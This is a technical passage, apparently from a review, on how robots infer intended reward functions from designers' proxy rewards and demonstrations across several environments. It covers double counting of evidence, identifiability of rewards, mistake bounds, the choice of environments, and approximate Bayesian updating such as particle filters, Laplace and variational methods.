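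The formula suggests why, since it counts only the behaviour a proxy produces. If a joint reward and separate rewards had both produced the desired route on all five maps, the robot would have inferred the same posterior from either. The remaining difference must therefore come from people failing to find a single list of weights that works on every map. Independent design helps by making it easier for people to supply good evidence.

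This also explains where the advantage disappears. In three further experiments on grid maps, with 80 participants each, Ratner and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problem:

| What they varied | Where independent design helped | Where the advantage faded |
|---|---|---|
| How many lists of weights produce the desired route on each map | Many lists work on each map, so each map is easy by itself | With few workable lists per map, the reduction in regret was no longer significant |
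| How many of the five terrains appear on each map | Three or four | About equal to joint design with two or with all five |
| Number of maps | Lower regret and easier to use throughout, and clearly faster with five maps | No significant saving in time with three, seven or nine maps |

Dividing the task into maps doesn't make it smaller when every map has all five terrains, because the person still has to balance all five weights each time. If each map has only two terrains, the trade-offs are so simple that joint design is easy too. The terrain experiment's clearest result was in the ratings for ease of use. The differences in time and regret were weaker and weren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

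Across these experiments, independent design took 25.7% less time and had 43.6% less regret, much smaller reductions than in the main studies. The smaller reductions are probably the better guide to an arbitrary design problem, because the researchers chose the original grid maps to have the partial overlap of features that suits the method. They argue that real driving scenes also overlap partially, since no single scene contains every kind of weather, traffic and road.

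In the experiment on workable lists, people took longer on maps where few lists of weights produced the route, but those maps led to lower regret. The easiest maps for the designer can be the least informative for the robot, because almost any weights would have worked on them.

### When the designer revises one reward

Many engineers will still want a single reward function that they can read and edit. He and Dragan give the agent a rule for each way of working. In independent mode, the designer writes a reward for the newest environment only, and the agent scores it there, as in Ratner and colleagues' method. In joint mode, the designer revises her reward so that it works in every environment so far, and the agent scores the revision on all of them:

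P(revised proxy | w, M₁ … Mₖ) ∝ exp(β × total intended reward over M₁ … Mₖ if the robot follows the revised proxy)

The agent then multiplies its existing belief by this likelihood. He and Dragan state that this step assumes each revised proxy is independent of the earlier ones. That would be reasonable if a new engineer wrote a reward from scratch each time, but it is harder to accept when a designer changes one number in the previous reward.

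He and Dragan don't work out what happens when the assumption fails, but it is easy to calculate for the grass and lava maps. After the grass map, the robot's probability of a grass penalty is 0.731, as before. The designer then sees the lava map, adds a lava penalty to her reward and leaves the grass weight alone. In joint mode, the robot scores the revised reward on both maps. If equally many proxies lead to each of the four combinations of routes, the likelihood splits into one factor for each map. The lava factor is new evidence and raises the probability of a lava penalty to 0.785, as it should. The robot has already used the grass factor, but it applies it again. The odds of a grass penalty were 2.718 to 1, and multiplying them by another 2.718 makes them 7.389 to 1. The probability therefore rises from 0.731 to 0.881, although nobody has provided any new information about grass.

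Each later revision repeats the error. After ten rounds in which the designer never changes the grass weight, the agent has counted her one decision about grass ten times, and the odds reach about 22,000 to 1. The order of the environments also affects the result, because the agent counts the earliest one most often. If the lava map comes first, the agent ends at 0.930 for lava and 0.731 for grass, compared with 0.785 and 0.881 in the opposite order.

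The evidence may be worth more than one count but less than two. If a designer reruns the grass map, looks at the route and keeps the weight, she gives the robot some confirmation, since she might have noticed a mistake. The robot can't tell from the weights alone whether she did this. It would also need to know which maps she checked, which a simulator could log.

Independent mode avoids most of the problem. If the designer copies her grass weight into the reward for the lava map, the weight doesn't affect the robot's route there, so it adds no evidence. It would count again only on a new map that also contains grass.

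The experiments by He and Dragan weren't designed to detect double counting. They simulated a designer who tuned a car's reward for merging into another lane, and ran nine rounds in each mode. When their method chose the environments, the average of the posterior led to lower regret in new traffic scenes than the designer's latest proxy did, in both modes. But the simulated designer drew a fresh proxy in every round, so the independence assumption was true by construction. In a further study with 14 robotics experts, nobody knew the intended reward, so the researchers counted violations such as collisions and driving off the track. Regret and violation counts measure how well the car drives on its best guess, but not whether its confidence in that guess is justified.

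There is some reason to doubt the agent's confidence even in the simulations. The agent interpreted each proxy with β = 1, but the simulated designer's β was 0.1 divided by the number of environments. The agent therefore treated the designer as ten times more reliable than she was with one environment and 50 times more reliable with five. He and Dragan divided β by the number of environments to keep the proxies noisy, because a proxy for several environments otherwise came very close to the intended reward.

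In the grass and lava example, also dividing the agent's β by the number of environments would reduce the double-counted probability for grass from 0.881 to 0.818, which is still too high. It would weaken the new evidence about lava too, from 0.785 to 0.700.

### Removing evidence that has already counted

A cleaner solution is to go back to the original prior and score only the latest joint reward, once, on all the environments. Ratner and colleagues treated a joint reward this way in their comparison. In the example, this gives 0.731 for grass and 0.785 for lava, the same as two independent rewards. However, the robot discards whatever the earlier versions revealed separately, which would be a loss if different engineers had written them.

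Researchers who work on networks of sensors and robots have a more general solution. They face the same problem when two machines pool their beliefs, because both may have received the same measurement from a third. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) describes a rule in which the machines multiply their two distributions and divide by the distribution that represents their common information. Without the division, according to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), the network eventually arrives at overconfident and incorrect beliefs, a failure known as "rumor propagation".

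The same rule would work for revised rewards. For grass, the robot's old belief and the revised reward taken alone each give odds of 2.718 to 1, and both rest on the same information. Multiplying the two and dividing by 2.718 leaves the odds at 2.718 to 1, or a probability of 0.731. It is hard to know what information the two share, because designers usually don't record why they left a weight alone. A sensor network, by contrast, can record where each measurement has been.

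Double counting makes a robot too sure of a conclusion that its evidence supports, but other links between pieces of evidence can lead it to the wrong conclusion. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a bag of groceries towards the wrong container. Participants were supposed to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but they could push only one arm at a time. Their best strategy was to push one arm towards the right container, which distorted the bag a little, and then push the other to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the pushes separately takes the first one as a sign that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

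Nine participants each corrected the arms in five trials, and the robot had to identify the intended reward among three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence of corrections, but 31% of the time, no better than guessing, when it treated them as independent. The study was small and accuracy varied a good deal between participants, but the gap is large.

Li and colleagues' method fits the sequential rule if the whole series of pushes counts as one batch. The rule requires batches to be independent of each other, but the observation model can allow for any connection between pushes within a batch. Their observation model scores a series by the reward of every intermediate trajectory, with less weight on the earlier ones, minus the person's effort. The robot can still learn while the person is pushing. After each new push, it returns to the belief it held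 before the series and scores all the pushes so far together, so no push counts twice.

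## What can several environments reveal that one cannot?

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building where two ramps lead out of the lobby, the left one to the loading bay and the right one to the front door. The staff usually send the robot up the left ramp. They may want it at the loading bay, in which case getting there is worth 1 point. Or they may want it to keep off the right ramp, which wheelchair users need, in which case using that ramp is worth −1 point. Under both rewards the left ramp is better by exactly 1 point, so the staff would choose it equally often, whatever the value of β. The odds between the two rewards therefore wouldn't change even if the robot watched ten thousand trips.

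In the building next door, the right ramp goes to the loading bay and the left ramp to the front door, and wheelchair users again need the right ramp. The right ramp is now better by 1 point if the staff want the robot at the loading bay, while the left is better by 1 point if they want the right ramp clear. At β = 1, a single trip up the right ramp raises the probability of the loading-bay reward from 0.5 to 0.731.

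The two buildings have the same features and differ only in where each action leads, which researchers call the environment's dynamics. In the lava example, by contrast, the new environment has a feature that the old one lacked.

### What unlimited evidence leaves open

Even when a person always makes the best choice, one environment may also leave the size of a penalty uncertain. In the town centre, the side street takes two minutes longer than the direct route but displaces two fewer pedestrians. If each minute loses half a point, an engineer who always picks the side street shows only that the penalty per displaced person is more than half a point. Penalties of 1 and 4 fit equally well. The engineer's choice on another street can distinguish between them. There, the direct route takes 10 minutes and displaces one person, while the detour takes 15 minutes and displaces no one. With a penalty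 of 1, the direct route scores higher (−6 against −7.5), and with a penalty of 4, the detour does (−7.5 against −9).

An engineer who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more in the town centre than one who never does, provided the robot knows how reliable she is. If her reliability β is 1, she would take the side street 73.1% of the time with a penalty of 1 and 99.9% of the time with a penalty of 4, so the robot could eventually tell which penalty is right. If the robot doesn't know β, it can't tell, because a penalty of 4 with β = 1/7 also gives 73.1%. It could distinguish these two explanations by watching her on the other street, where she would take the detour 18% of the time if the penalty is 1 and β = 1, and 55% of the time if the penalty is 4 and β = 1/7.

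When a task takes many steps, ambiguity remains even if the robot knows β and knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each state. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, these frequencies determine how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is overall. The robot can therefore write

Q*(s, a) = (1/β) × ln π(a | s) + c(s)

where π(a | s) is the frequency of action a in state s, and c(s) can be any number. The reward for a step is Q* minus the discounted value of the state that comes next. Each choice of the numbers c(s) gives a different reward function, and all of these functions produce exactly the same behaviour. An environment with 100 states leaves 100 numbers free.

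A second environment with different dynamics gives another expression for the same reward. Setting the two expressions equal produces one equation for every state and action. With four actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknown numbers, 100 from each environment. If 199 of the equations are independent, only one number remains undetermined, and changing it adds the same constant to every reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) with showing that, under certain conditions, experts who act under different dynamics reveal the reward up to a constant. In the model above, the condition is that 199 equations are independent. This depends only on the dynamics and the discounting, so an engineer could check it before collecting any data.

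The condition fails if the environments are too similar. Suppose the second environment differs from the first in only one state. The same values of c(s) still satisfy the equations for the other 99 states, so the change adds at most four restrictions, one per action, and at least 96 of the values stay free. The calculation also assumes that the robot sees what the person does in every state, which is unrealistic if the person never visits some states.

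The leftover constant usually doesn't matter. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proved that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. The paper's tasks never end, so the constant adds the same amount to every policy's score. The constant would matter if the robot could finish early, since a constant penalty per step makes short trips more attractive.

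### Why better feedback doesn't close the gap

Demonstrations reveal only what is best. Larian and colleagues show that asking a person to compare any two trajectories narrows down the reward further than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do, when feedback is unlimited and the person makes no mistakes. They also prove that even these comparisons can leave the reward ambiguous.

Their theorem concerns the differences in features between pairs of trajectories. If a second environment allows a difference that cannot be produced by adding and scaling the differences possible in the first, then some wrong reward agrees with all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. The proof constructs such a reward by finding a change to the weights that affects no comparison in the first environment, then making that change large enough to reverse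 a comparison in the second.

For example, suppose the intended weights for the grass and lava maps are −1 for each step, −1 for each grass cell and −5 for each lava cell. No route on the grass map touches lava, so raising the lava weight changes no score there. On the lava map, the dirt route scores −3 and the shortcut −7, so raising the lava weight by more than 4 points makes the shortcut score higher.

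The theorem guarantees only that the wrong reward compares some pair of trajectories wrongly in the second environment. The ambiguity may be harmless, because both could be trajectories that no sensible agent would take. To see how much the ambiguity varies, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 small grid layouts with the same two terrain features and found which rewards were consistent with optimal behaviour on each. Some layouts left only a narrow range of rewards and others a wide one. In one pair of layouts, every reward that fitted the first also fitted the second, but not the other way round. A teacher could therefore use only the first layout and lose nothing, but using only the second would leave the agent open to errors on the first.

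When several rewards still fit the evidence, which one the agent favors depends on its prior, and it is hard to make a prior neutral. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior for an agent that knows nothing about the reward. But Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 generally makes some of the policies an expert might demonstrate more likely than others.

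A prior over rewards can be neutral in one environment and biased in another. Suppose a robot can end up in one of three rooms, A, B or C, and its prior treats their rewards as independent and uniform between −1 and 1. In a building with one door to each room, each door is the best choice with probability 1/3. In a second building, the left door leads to room A and the right door leads to a corridor with rooms B and C. The right door is then the best choice with probability 2/3, even before the robot has seen anyone use it.

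Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that don't favour any of the policies an expert might demonstrate. However, an agent that learns in both buildings has to start from a single prior, and the calculation suggests that no prior will look neutral everywhere. One could also defend the uniform prior. The right door offers more chances of a good room, so perhaps the robot should expect people to use it more.

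### Learning from a series of tasks

Amin and colleagues study an agent that performs a series of tasks for one person. Each task has its own dynamics and task reward R, both known to the agent. The person also has a reward θ, which is the same in every task but unknown to the agent, and wants the agent to maximise θ + R. In their example, R rewards a car for parallel parking, while θ covers courtesy towards other drivers, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars.

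For each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy is within ε of the best possible, the person says nothing. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the person shows it the optimal policy. The aim is to make few mistakes in total, however long the series of tasks is.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It uses an environment in which each state offers two actions, to stay forever or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The agent sets the task reward R(s) and watches what the person does in state s. If she stays, θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if she leaves, it is at most 0.

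For example, suppose θ(s) is −0.3 and the agent knows only that it lies between −1 and 1:

| Task reward R(s) | θ(s) + R(s) | What the person does | Remaining range for θ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Stays | −0.5 to 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | Leaves | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 0.375 | 0.075 | Stays | −0.375 to −0.25 |

After four demonstrations, the midpoint of the range is −0.3125, which is within 0.1 of the true value. Each demonstration halves the range, so the number required grows only with log(1/ε). It doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows what the person does in every state, but this makes a demonstration with 5,000 states very large. The search also needs every demonstration to be correct, because a single wrong one sends it into the wrong half of the range.

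### When the agent can't choose the tasks

Amin and colleagues also consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the tasks to cause as many mistakes as possible. There are d unknown weights, each between −1 and 1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of weights that it still considers possible, and plans as if the centre were correct.

Suppose the agent makes a mistake. Let v be the difference between the features of the person's behaviour and those of the agent's. The person's behaviour is better by more than ε under the intended weights, but no better under the centre c. The known task reward contributes equally to both comparisons, so subtracting one from the other leaves

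(θ − c) · v > ε

The intended weights therefore lie on one side of a cut through the centre, and the agent discards the other half. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. Each step multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), a standard result from linear programming. With five weights, each mistake reduces the region's volume by at least 8%.

The shrinking has to stop somewhere. The features are scaled so that no cut can remove a list of weights that differs from the intended one by less than ε/2 in every position. A small ball of radius ε/4 therefore always survives. The region starts out as a ball of radius √d, and comparing the two volumes limits the number of mistakes:

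mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

For d = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 60 × ln(89.4), or 269.6, so the agent makes at most 269 mistakes. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the limit only to 407, but increasing the number of weights, d, to 50 while keeping ε at 0.1 raises it to 28,788.

Amin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid mistakes altogether, because an adversary can force on the order of d × log(1/ε) of them. The adversary asks about one weight at a time and sets the task reward so that the agent can do no better than guess. The agent gets about half of these tasks wrong, and each answer halves the range of possible values for that weight. In the example, the adversary can be sure of forcing roughly eight mistakes, which is far below the upper limit that the ellipsoid method guarantees.

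It isn't quite fair to compare these figures with the four demonstrations of the binary search, which look much better. The person in the binary search shows what to do in every state at once, while each of the adversary's tasks reveals one weight.

### Few mistakes without knowing the reward

The limit on mistakes holds even if the agent never learns the intended reward. Suppose the adversary sets the same task every day. After one demonstration, the agent can copy the person and never make another mistake. Many rewards still fit what it has seen, but it doesn't need to tell them apart while the task stays the same. If an unfamiliar task exposes a wrong weight, the agent's mistake rules out some of those rewards.

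A long run without mistakes is weak evidence that the agent has the right reward. The limit of 269 mistakes doesn't restrict when they happen, so one could come after years of good behaviour. It also doesn't restrict how large each loss is, since any loss above ε counts as one mistake. Amin and colleagues show that the agent has found the reward to within ε only once no possible task could cause another mistake, and an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't bring this about.

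They also examine a middle case, where the environment is fixed but the agent can choose the task rewards. How precisely the agent can learn θ then depends on how much the features of the available behaviours vary in every direction. A combination of features that never varies stays unknown, as in Larian and colleagues' theorem, even if the agent changes the task reward.

Unlike Bayesian updating, the ellipsoid method assigns no probabilities, so a list of weights is either possible or ruled out. If the person gives one bad demonstration, the agent may discard the intended weights, and the guaranteed limit on the agent's mistakes no longer holds. A Bayesian agent that expects the person to make mistakes only lowers the probability of the intended weights. At β = 1, one misleading choice between the ramps would lower the probability of the correct reward from 0.5 to 0.269, and one good choice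 would bring it back to 0.5. But the ellipsoid method's guarantee requires no prior and holds for any sequence of tasks. The ellipsoid is also a compact summary of the evidence. It is imperfect because each new ellipsoid extends a little beyond the remaining half of the old one, so it can readmit weights that the agent had already excluded.

Requiring a person to supervise every task and show a complete optimal policy is demanding, so Amin and colleagues extend their method to people who show only a single trajectory. The person has to start from the state where the agent went wrong, because a trajectory from the beginning might never reach that state. Single trajectories are also noisy, so the agent averages over several mistakes before it rules out any candidate rewards. The limit on mistakes then grows with 1/ε² rather than with log(1/ε).

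Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, object that a robot at home can't count on such an expert. Their robot only watches a person do various tasks. For example, it might notice during stretching exercises that someone has trouble with a shoulder, and later avoid suggesting that they keep cooking utensils on a high shelf. It knows what each task rewards but not how much the person cares about that task compared with everything else. They report that their algorithm learned to predict aspects of people's behaviour in a study of injury-prevention exercises, but the result is empirical and they give no limit on mistakes like the one above.

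### Choosing the next environment

Binary search works because the agent can create any task it likes. A more realistic agent might have a simulator with many road layouts and be able to ask a designer about a few of them. He and Dragan let the agent pick the environment from which it expects to learn the most:

information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer's answer

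He and Dragan measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the agent is certain. For each candidate environment, the agent works out how the designer might respond under each reward it considers possible, then calculates how much its uncertainty would fall on average. To keep the calculation manageable, they look only one step ahead, test a random sample of environments, and assume that the designer's next proxy will be the intended reward.

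Kleine Buening and colleagues use a different criterion, maximin Bayesian regret. For each environment, the agent finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its current beliefs. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest expected regret is largest. They argue that it is wasteful to reduce uncertainty about states that no good policy would ever visit.

The grass and lava maps show how the criteria can disagree. After one grass map, the robot's probability of a grass penalty is 0.731 and its probability of a lava penalty is 0.5. Suppose it can choose between three maps for the next round:

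| Next map | Information gain | Expected regret of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The same grass map again | 0.13 bits | 0.27 points |
| Three steps over dirt, or two steps including one lava cell | 0.47 bits | 0.50 points |
| Three steps over dirt, or three steps including one lava cell | 0.29 bits | 0 points |

Both criteria favour the map with the lava shortcut. They disagree about the map whose routes are equally long, because expected regret measures how badly the agent might do in an environment, which isn't quite the same as how much it would learn there. On that map the dirt route is never worse than the lava route, so the robot loses nothing by taking it and the expected regret is 0. The designer's choice would still be informative, because she would pick between the routes at random if lava were harmless and would almost always pick dirt if it weren't.

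An agent can use the regret criterion to decide when to stop. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the highest expected regret in a set of environments is 0, planning with the average reward is optimal in every one of them. The agent may still be uncertain about the reward, but that uncertainty makes no difference within that set.

### Do chosen environments help in practice?

He and Dragan compared choosing traffic scenes for their simulated car by information gain with two simpler methods, which were choosing at random and choosing the most difficult scenes, measured by how many cars and traffic cones were close by. With simulated designers and six starting scenes, information gain led to lower regret than either alternative, in both joint and independent mode. The current reward often failed in the scenes chosen by information gain, although the method doesn't select for failure.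 In one of them, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, a scene the difficulty measure would have rated as easy.

In He and Dragan's second study, 14 robotics experts designed rewards over four rounds with each of the three ways of choosing scenes. On seven tests, rewards from the information-gain condition led to the fewest violations on average. All the experts came from the researchers' own institution, and the tests miss some kinds of bad driving, such as tailgating. In several of the scenes that experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car passed all seven tests because it narrowly avoided a collision, so an engineer who searched for scenes by counting violations would have overlooked them.

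Mindermann and colleagues also use information gain, but their agent chooses questions within one environment. The calculation subtracts the part of the designer's uncertainty that is noise. Otherwise the agent might ask her to choose between two equally good behaviours, and it would learn little about what she wants from her unpredictable answer. In simulations, questions chosen this way led to much lower regret in new environments than random questions did. Building each question one option at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions.

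They also tried letting the designer set the weights of one or a few features while the agent fixed the others at informative values. This worked even with a single adjustable weight, which suggests that questions can be simple as long as the agent chooses them well. But choosing questions doesn't replace choosing environments, since no question can reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the environment.

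Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their criterion on a grid maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the agent could move the obstacles. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the agent had located all the goals and almost all the lava. An agent that watched the expert in the same maze every time found only the nearest goal, since the expert had no reason to go further. An agent given random mazes also did poorly, partly because some were impossible to solve and it learned nothing from them.

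For larger problems, they replaced the posterior with a set of separate reward estimates, one from each environment so far. The learner received 50 demonstrations, either all in one environment or spread over five (ten for the maze). They then trained new policies on the learned rewards and measured how well these did in ten unseen environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

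| Task | One environment | Several, chosen at random | Several, chosen by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

For the two walking robots, most of the improvement came from having several environments, and choosing them at random worked as well as choosing them carefully. Choosing by regret helped in the maze and for the swimmer, but the standard errors are as large as 12 points, so these differences are uncertain. More demonstrations in a single environment did not make up for the lack of other environments. In the maze, they brought no significant improvement for the learner that saw only one layout. The swimmer results also suggest that learning a reward is not always the best approach, because policies that simply imitated the expert's behaviour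 scored 110 or more in the unseen environments.

### What an informed teacher could achieve

Larian and colleagues instead let a teacher who knows the intended reward choose the environments. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, first lists every restriction on the weights that any feedback in any training environment could provide. The teacher picks the environment that covers the most restrictions, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining restrictions until all are covered. The teacher selects individual pieces of feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

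Larian and colleagues tested the method on 50 small plain grids and 50 grids with lava, holding back ten of each for evaluation. They compared it with a teacher who gave the same amount of feedback but chose it at random. Averaged over ten repetitions, the method left no regret on the held-out plain grids, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used, and almost none on the held-out lava grids. The random teacher left substantially more regret on the plain grids and some on the lava grids.

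The difference between the method and the random teacher came from which environments and feedback the teacher picked, not how many environments it used. With demonstrations on the plain grids, the method used 4.3 environments on average and the random teacher used 5.2. Emergency stops required the most environments, 12 on the lava grids, because each stop concerns only what would have happened next on one trajectory. In an illustration covering all 50 lava grids, stops also left some regret on many of them, while the other kinds of feedback left none.

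These results are best read as an estimate of how much well-chosen environments could help. The teacher can calculate which restrictions are missing because it knows the intended weights, which the agent is still trying to learn. The teacher also never makes a mistake, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

### Environments that nobody chose

All these ways of choosing environments apply during development. After deployment, the robot has to work in the customer's building or on the town's streets, and it usually can't move the obstacles to see what people would do. Larian and colleagues justify teaching on a training set by assuming that later environments come from the same distribution. According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the development set includes every scenario the robot will meet, and otherwise it may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

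Small changes to an environment can add useful variety with little effort. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest moving objects or adding obstacles, and they count a different car or time of day as a new environment. But the agent can choose only from the environments that someone has made available. If none of the simulator's maps contains lava, they all have zero information gain about lava, and nothing prompts the agent to request a map with lava.

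## How can the beliefs be carried forward without keeping all the evidence?

The robot in the grass and lava example can store everything it has learned as four probabilities, because it considers only four candidate rewards. Real reward weights can take many more values. With 100 possible values for each of six weights, there are a trillion candidates, too many to list. The robot therefore needs a description of its posterior that stays the same size no matter how many environments it visits.

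An exact description of this kind exists in some special cases. Suppose engineers could simply tell the robot a penalty, with random errors that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the robot's prior was also Gaussian. The posterior would then be Gaussian too, so the robot would need only its mean and variance. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, give the update for this case:

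1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + 1 / error variance

new mean = new variance × (old mean / old variance + report / error variance)

Precision is the inverse of variance, and each report adds its precision to the total. If the robot starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an engineer reports a penalty of 2 with an error variance of 1, the new mean is 1 and the new variance is 0.5.

The Boltzmann model isn't so convenient. A Gaussian prior multiplied by a Boltzmann likelihood is no longer Gaussian, and after ten environments the posterior contains ten such factors, each with its own normalising constant. In general, the only exact summary is the evidence itself. A robot that doesn't want to keep the evidence has to replace the posterior with something simpler after every batch:

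qₖ(w) = a simple approximation to P(Dₖ | w, Mₖ) × qₖ₋₁(w), rescaled

Here q is the approximate belief. The old belief qₖ₋₁ already contains an error, so each update approximates an approximation. Later evidence about the same weights can correct an early error, but evidence about other weights leaves it in place. Once the robot has discarded the old batches, it can't check its belief against them.

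### A sample of candidates

A particle filter represents the belief with a fixed number of candidate rewards, called particles. When a batch arrives, the robot gives each particle an importance weight proportional to the likelihood, P(Dₖ | w, Mₖ). It then draws a new set of the same size from the old one, with probabilities given by these weights. Particles with high weights end up with several copies, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

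He and Dragan used 500 particles for a car whose reward has six weights, so the belief takes up 3,000 numbers however many traffic scenes it is based on. Particles can represent a posterior of any shape, but 500 of them cover six dimensions sparsely. A regular grid of 500 points would allow fewer than three values for each weight. Adding particles requires more computation because the car has to plan a trajectory for each one in each scene. Comparing 64 possible scenes for the next round meant solving 32,000 planning problems, which took about four minutes.

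A candidate with no surviving copies can never return, because the robot draws each new set from the previous one. Suppose 5 of the 500 particles carry the intended reward, and an engineer mistakenly picks a route that is 1 point worse under the intended reward and 1 point better under all the others. At β = 1, the probability of the intended reward falls from 1% to 0.37%. The new set will contain two copies on average, but there is a 16% chance that it contains none. If the engineer's next ten choices are all good, exact updating would raise the probability to 98.8%, but it would stay at 0 for a robot that has lost all the copies.

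Resampling can also make the robot more certain about things it has no evidence on. If a grass map is so informative that almost all the importance falls on ten particles, the next set will contain only about ten different lava weights. The map had no lava, so the posterior over the lava weight should have stayed as wide as the prior.

The usual remedy is to move the particles a little after resampling, so that new candidates appear. He and Dragan don't describe such a step. Small random moves take little computation but make the belief less precise. Moves that leave the posterior unchanged require the likelihood of all the earlier batches, so those batches must be stored.

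### A Gaussian fitted at each step

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its highest point. The robot stores the best list of weights, wₖ, and a table of precisions, Λₖ, which also records how the weights depend on each other. The update is

wₖ = the w that maximises log P(Dₖ | w, Mₖ) − ½ (w − wₖ₋₁)ᵀ Λₖ₋₁ (w − wₖ₋₁)

Λₖ = Λₖ₋₁ + Hₖ

The subtracted term penalizes moving away from the old weights, most steeply in the directions where the old belief was most precise. Hₖ, the curvature of the log-likelihood at the new weights wₖ, measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from wₖ. For six weights, the robot stores the weights themselves and the 21 distinct entries of the table, or 27 numbers in total.

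Suppose, for example, that the robot in the town centre knows it loses half a point per minute and estimates the penalty per displaced pedestrian at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. At a penalty of 0.5, the direct route and the side street are equally good. An engineer then picks the side street. With β = 1, the Laplace approximation gives a penalty of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so the approximation slightly underestimates both the penalty and the uncertainty.

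The Gaussian handles missing features better than particles do. If a map has no lava, the likelihood doesn't depend on the lava weight, so that weight keeps the same mean and precision as long as the old belief didn't correlate it with the other terrain weights.

However, a Gaussian has only one peak. In Ramachandran and Amir's example, the expert kept taking an action that could lead to three states, any of which might have been the goal. A Laplace approximation would describe the rewards close to one of these explanations and give almost no probability to the others. If that explanation is wrong, the robot will need a lot of evidence to abandon it.

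### A variational distribution

Variational inference also starts by choosing a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, but it looks for the member of the family that best matches the posterior as a whole. Kessler and colleagues give the sequential version, in which the robot picks the q that minimises

KL(q ‖ qₖ₋₁) − average of log P(Dₖ | w, Mₖ) when w is drawn from q

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the new belief close to the old one, and the second favors beliefs that explain the new batch. If q could be any distribution, the minimum would be the exact Bayesian posterior. The error comes from restricting q to the simple family and from any error already in qₖ₋₁.

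Many applications use a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent, so each has its own mean and variance. This saves a great deal of memory when there are many weights, because a full precision matrix for a million weights would have about 500 billion distinct entries.

The two buildings with ramps show how this saving can lose information. Let a be the value of getting the robot to the loading bay and b the penalty for using the right ramp. In the first building, the left ramp is better by a + b. After 500 trips, 73.1% of them up the left ramp, a robot with β = 1 can infer that a + b is close to 1, but not how much of that is a and how much is b. If it started with a Gaussian prior for each, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it now estimates each at about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

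A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the precision table, which holds one precision per weight, gives a standard deviation of 0.10 instead. A variational Gaussian with independent weights gives nearly the same figure. Both make the robot seven times too certain about each weight.

The mistake does no harm until the robot goes next door, where the right ramp is better by a − b. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0, so the staff send the robot up the right ramp 73.1% of the time. A robot that kept the link between a and b would need two or three trips to move its estimate of a − b halfway to the truth, while the robot with the independent weights would need about 230. When there are only a few reward weights, there is little reason to discard the full table.

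### The same recursion in neural networks

Continual learning is the study of models that learn a series of tasks without access to the data from earlier ones. Kessler and colleagues write its Bayesian form as

P(θ | D₁, …, Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | θ) × P(θ | D₁, …, Dₖ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights of a neural network. This is the rule for updating beliefs about the intended reward, with network weights in place of reward weights and tasks in place of environments. It relies on the same assumption, that the batches are independent once θ is fixed. If the reward function is itself a neural network, θ is the list of reward weights and the two problems become one.

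Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a diagonal Laplace approximation to this rule. After each task, the method estimates how much every weight matters to performance on that task. While the network learns the next one, the method adds a penalty

½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

to the training loss, with an adjustable strength. Fᵢ is the estimated importance of weight i and plays the part of a precision. Variational continual learning, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2018, uses the variational update with an independent Gaussian for each weight.

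Researchers developed both methods to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do old tasks as it learns new ones. Ordinary training carries forward only the weights, with no record of which ones mattered, so learning a new task can overwrite any of them. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) notes that starting from the old weights and hoping the new ones stay close isn't enough. Its method also updates a quadratic penalty with each new task, but uses a Kronecker-factored approximation, which compactly keeps some of the links between weights that a diagonal approximation discards.

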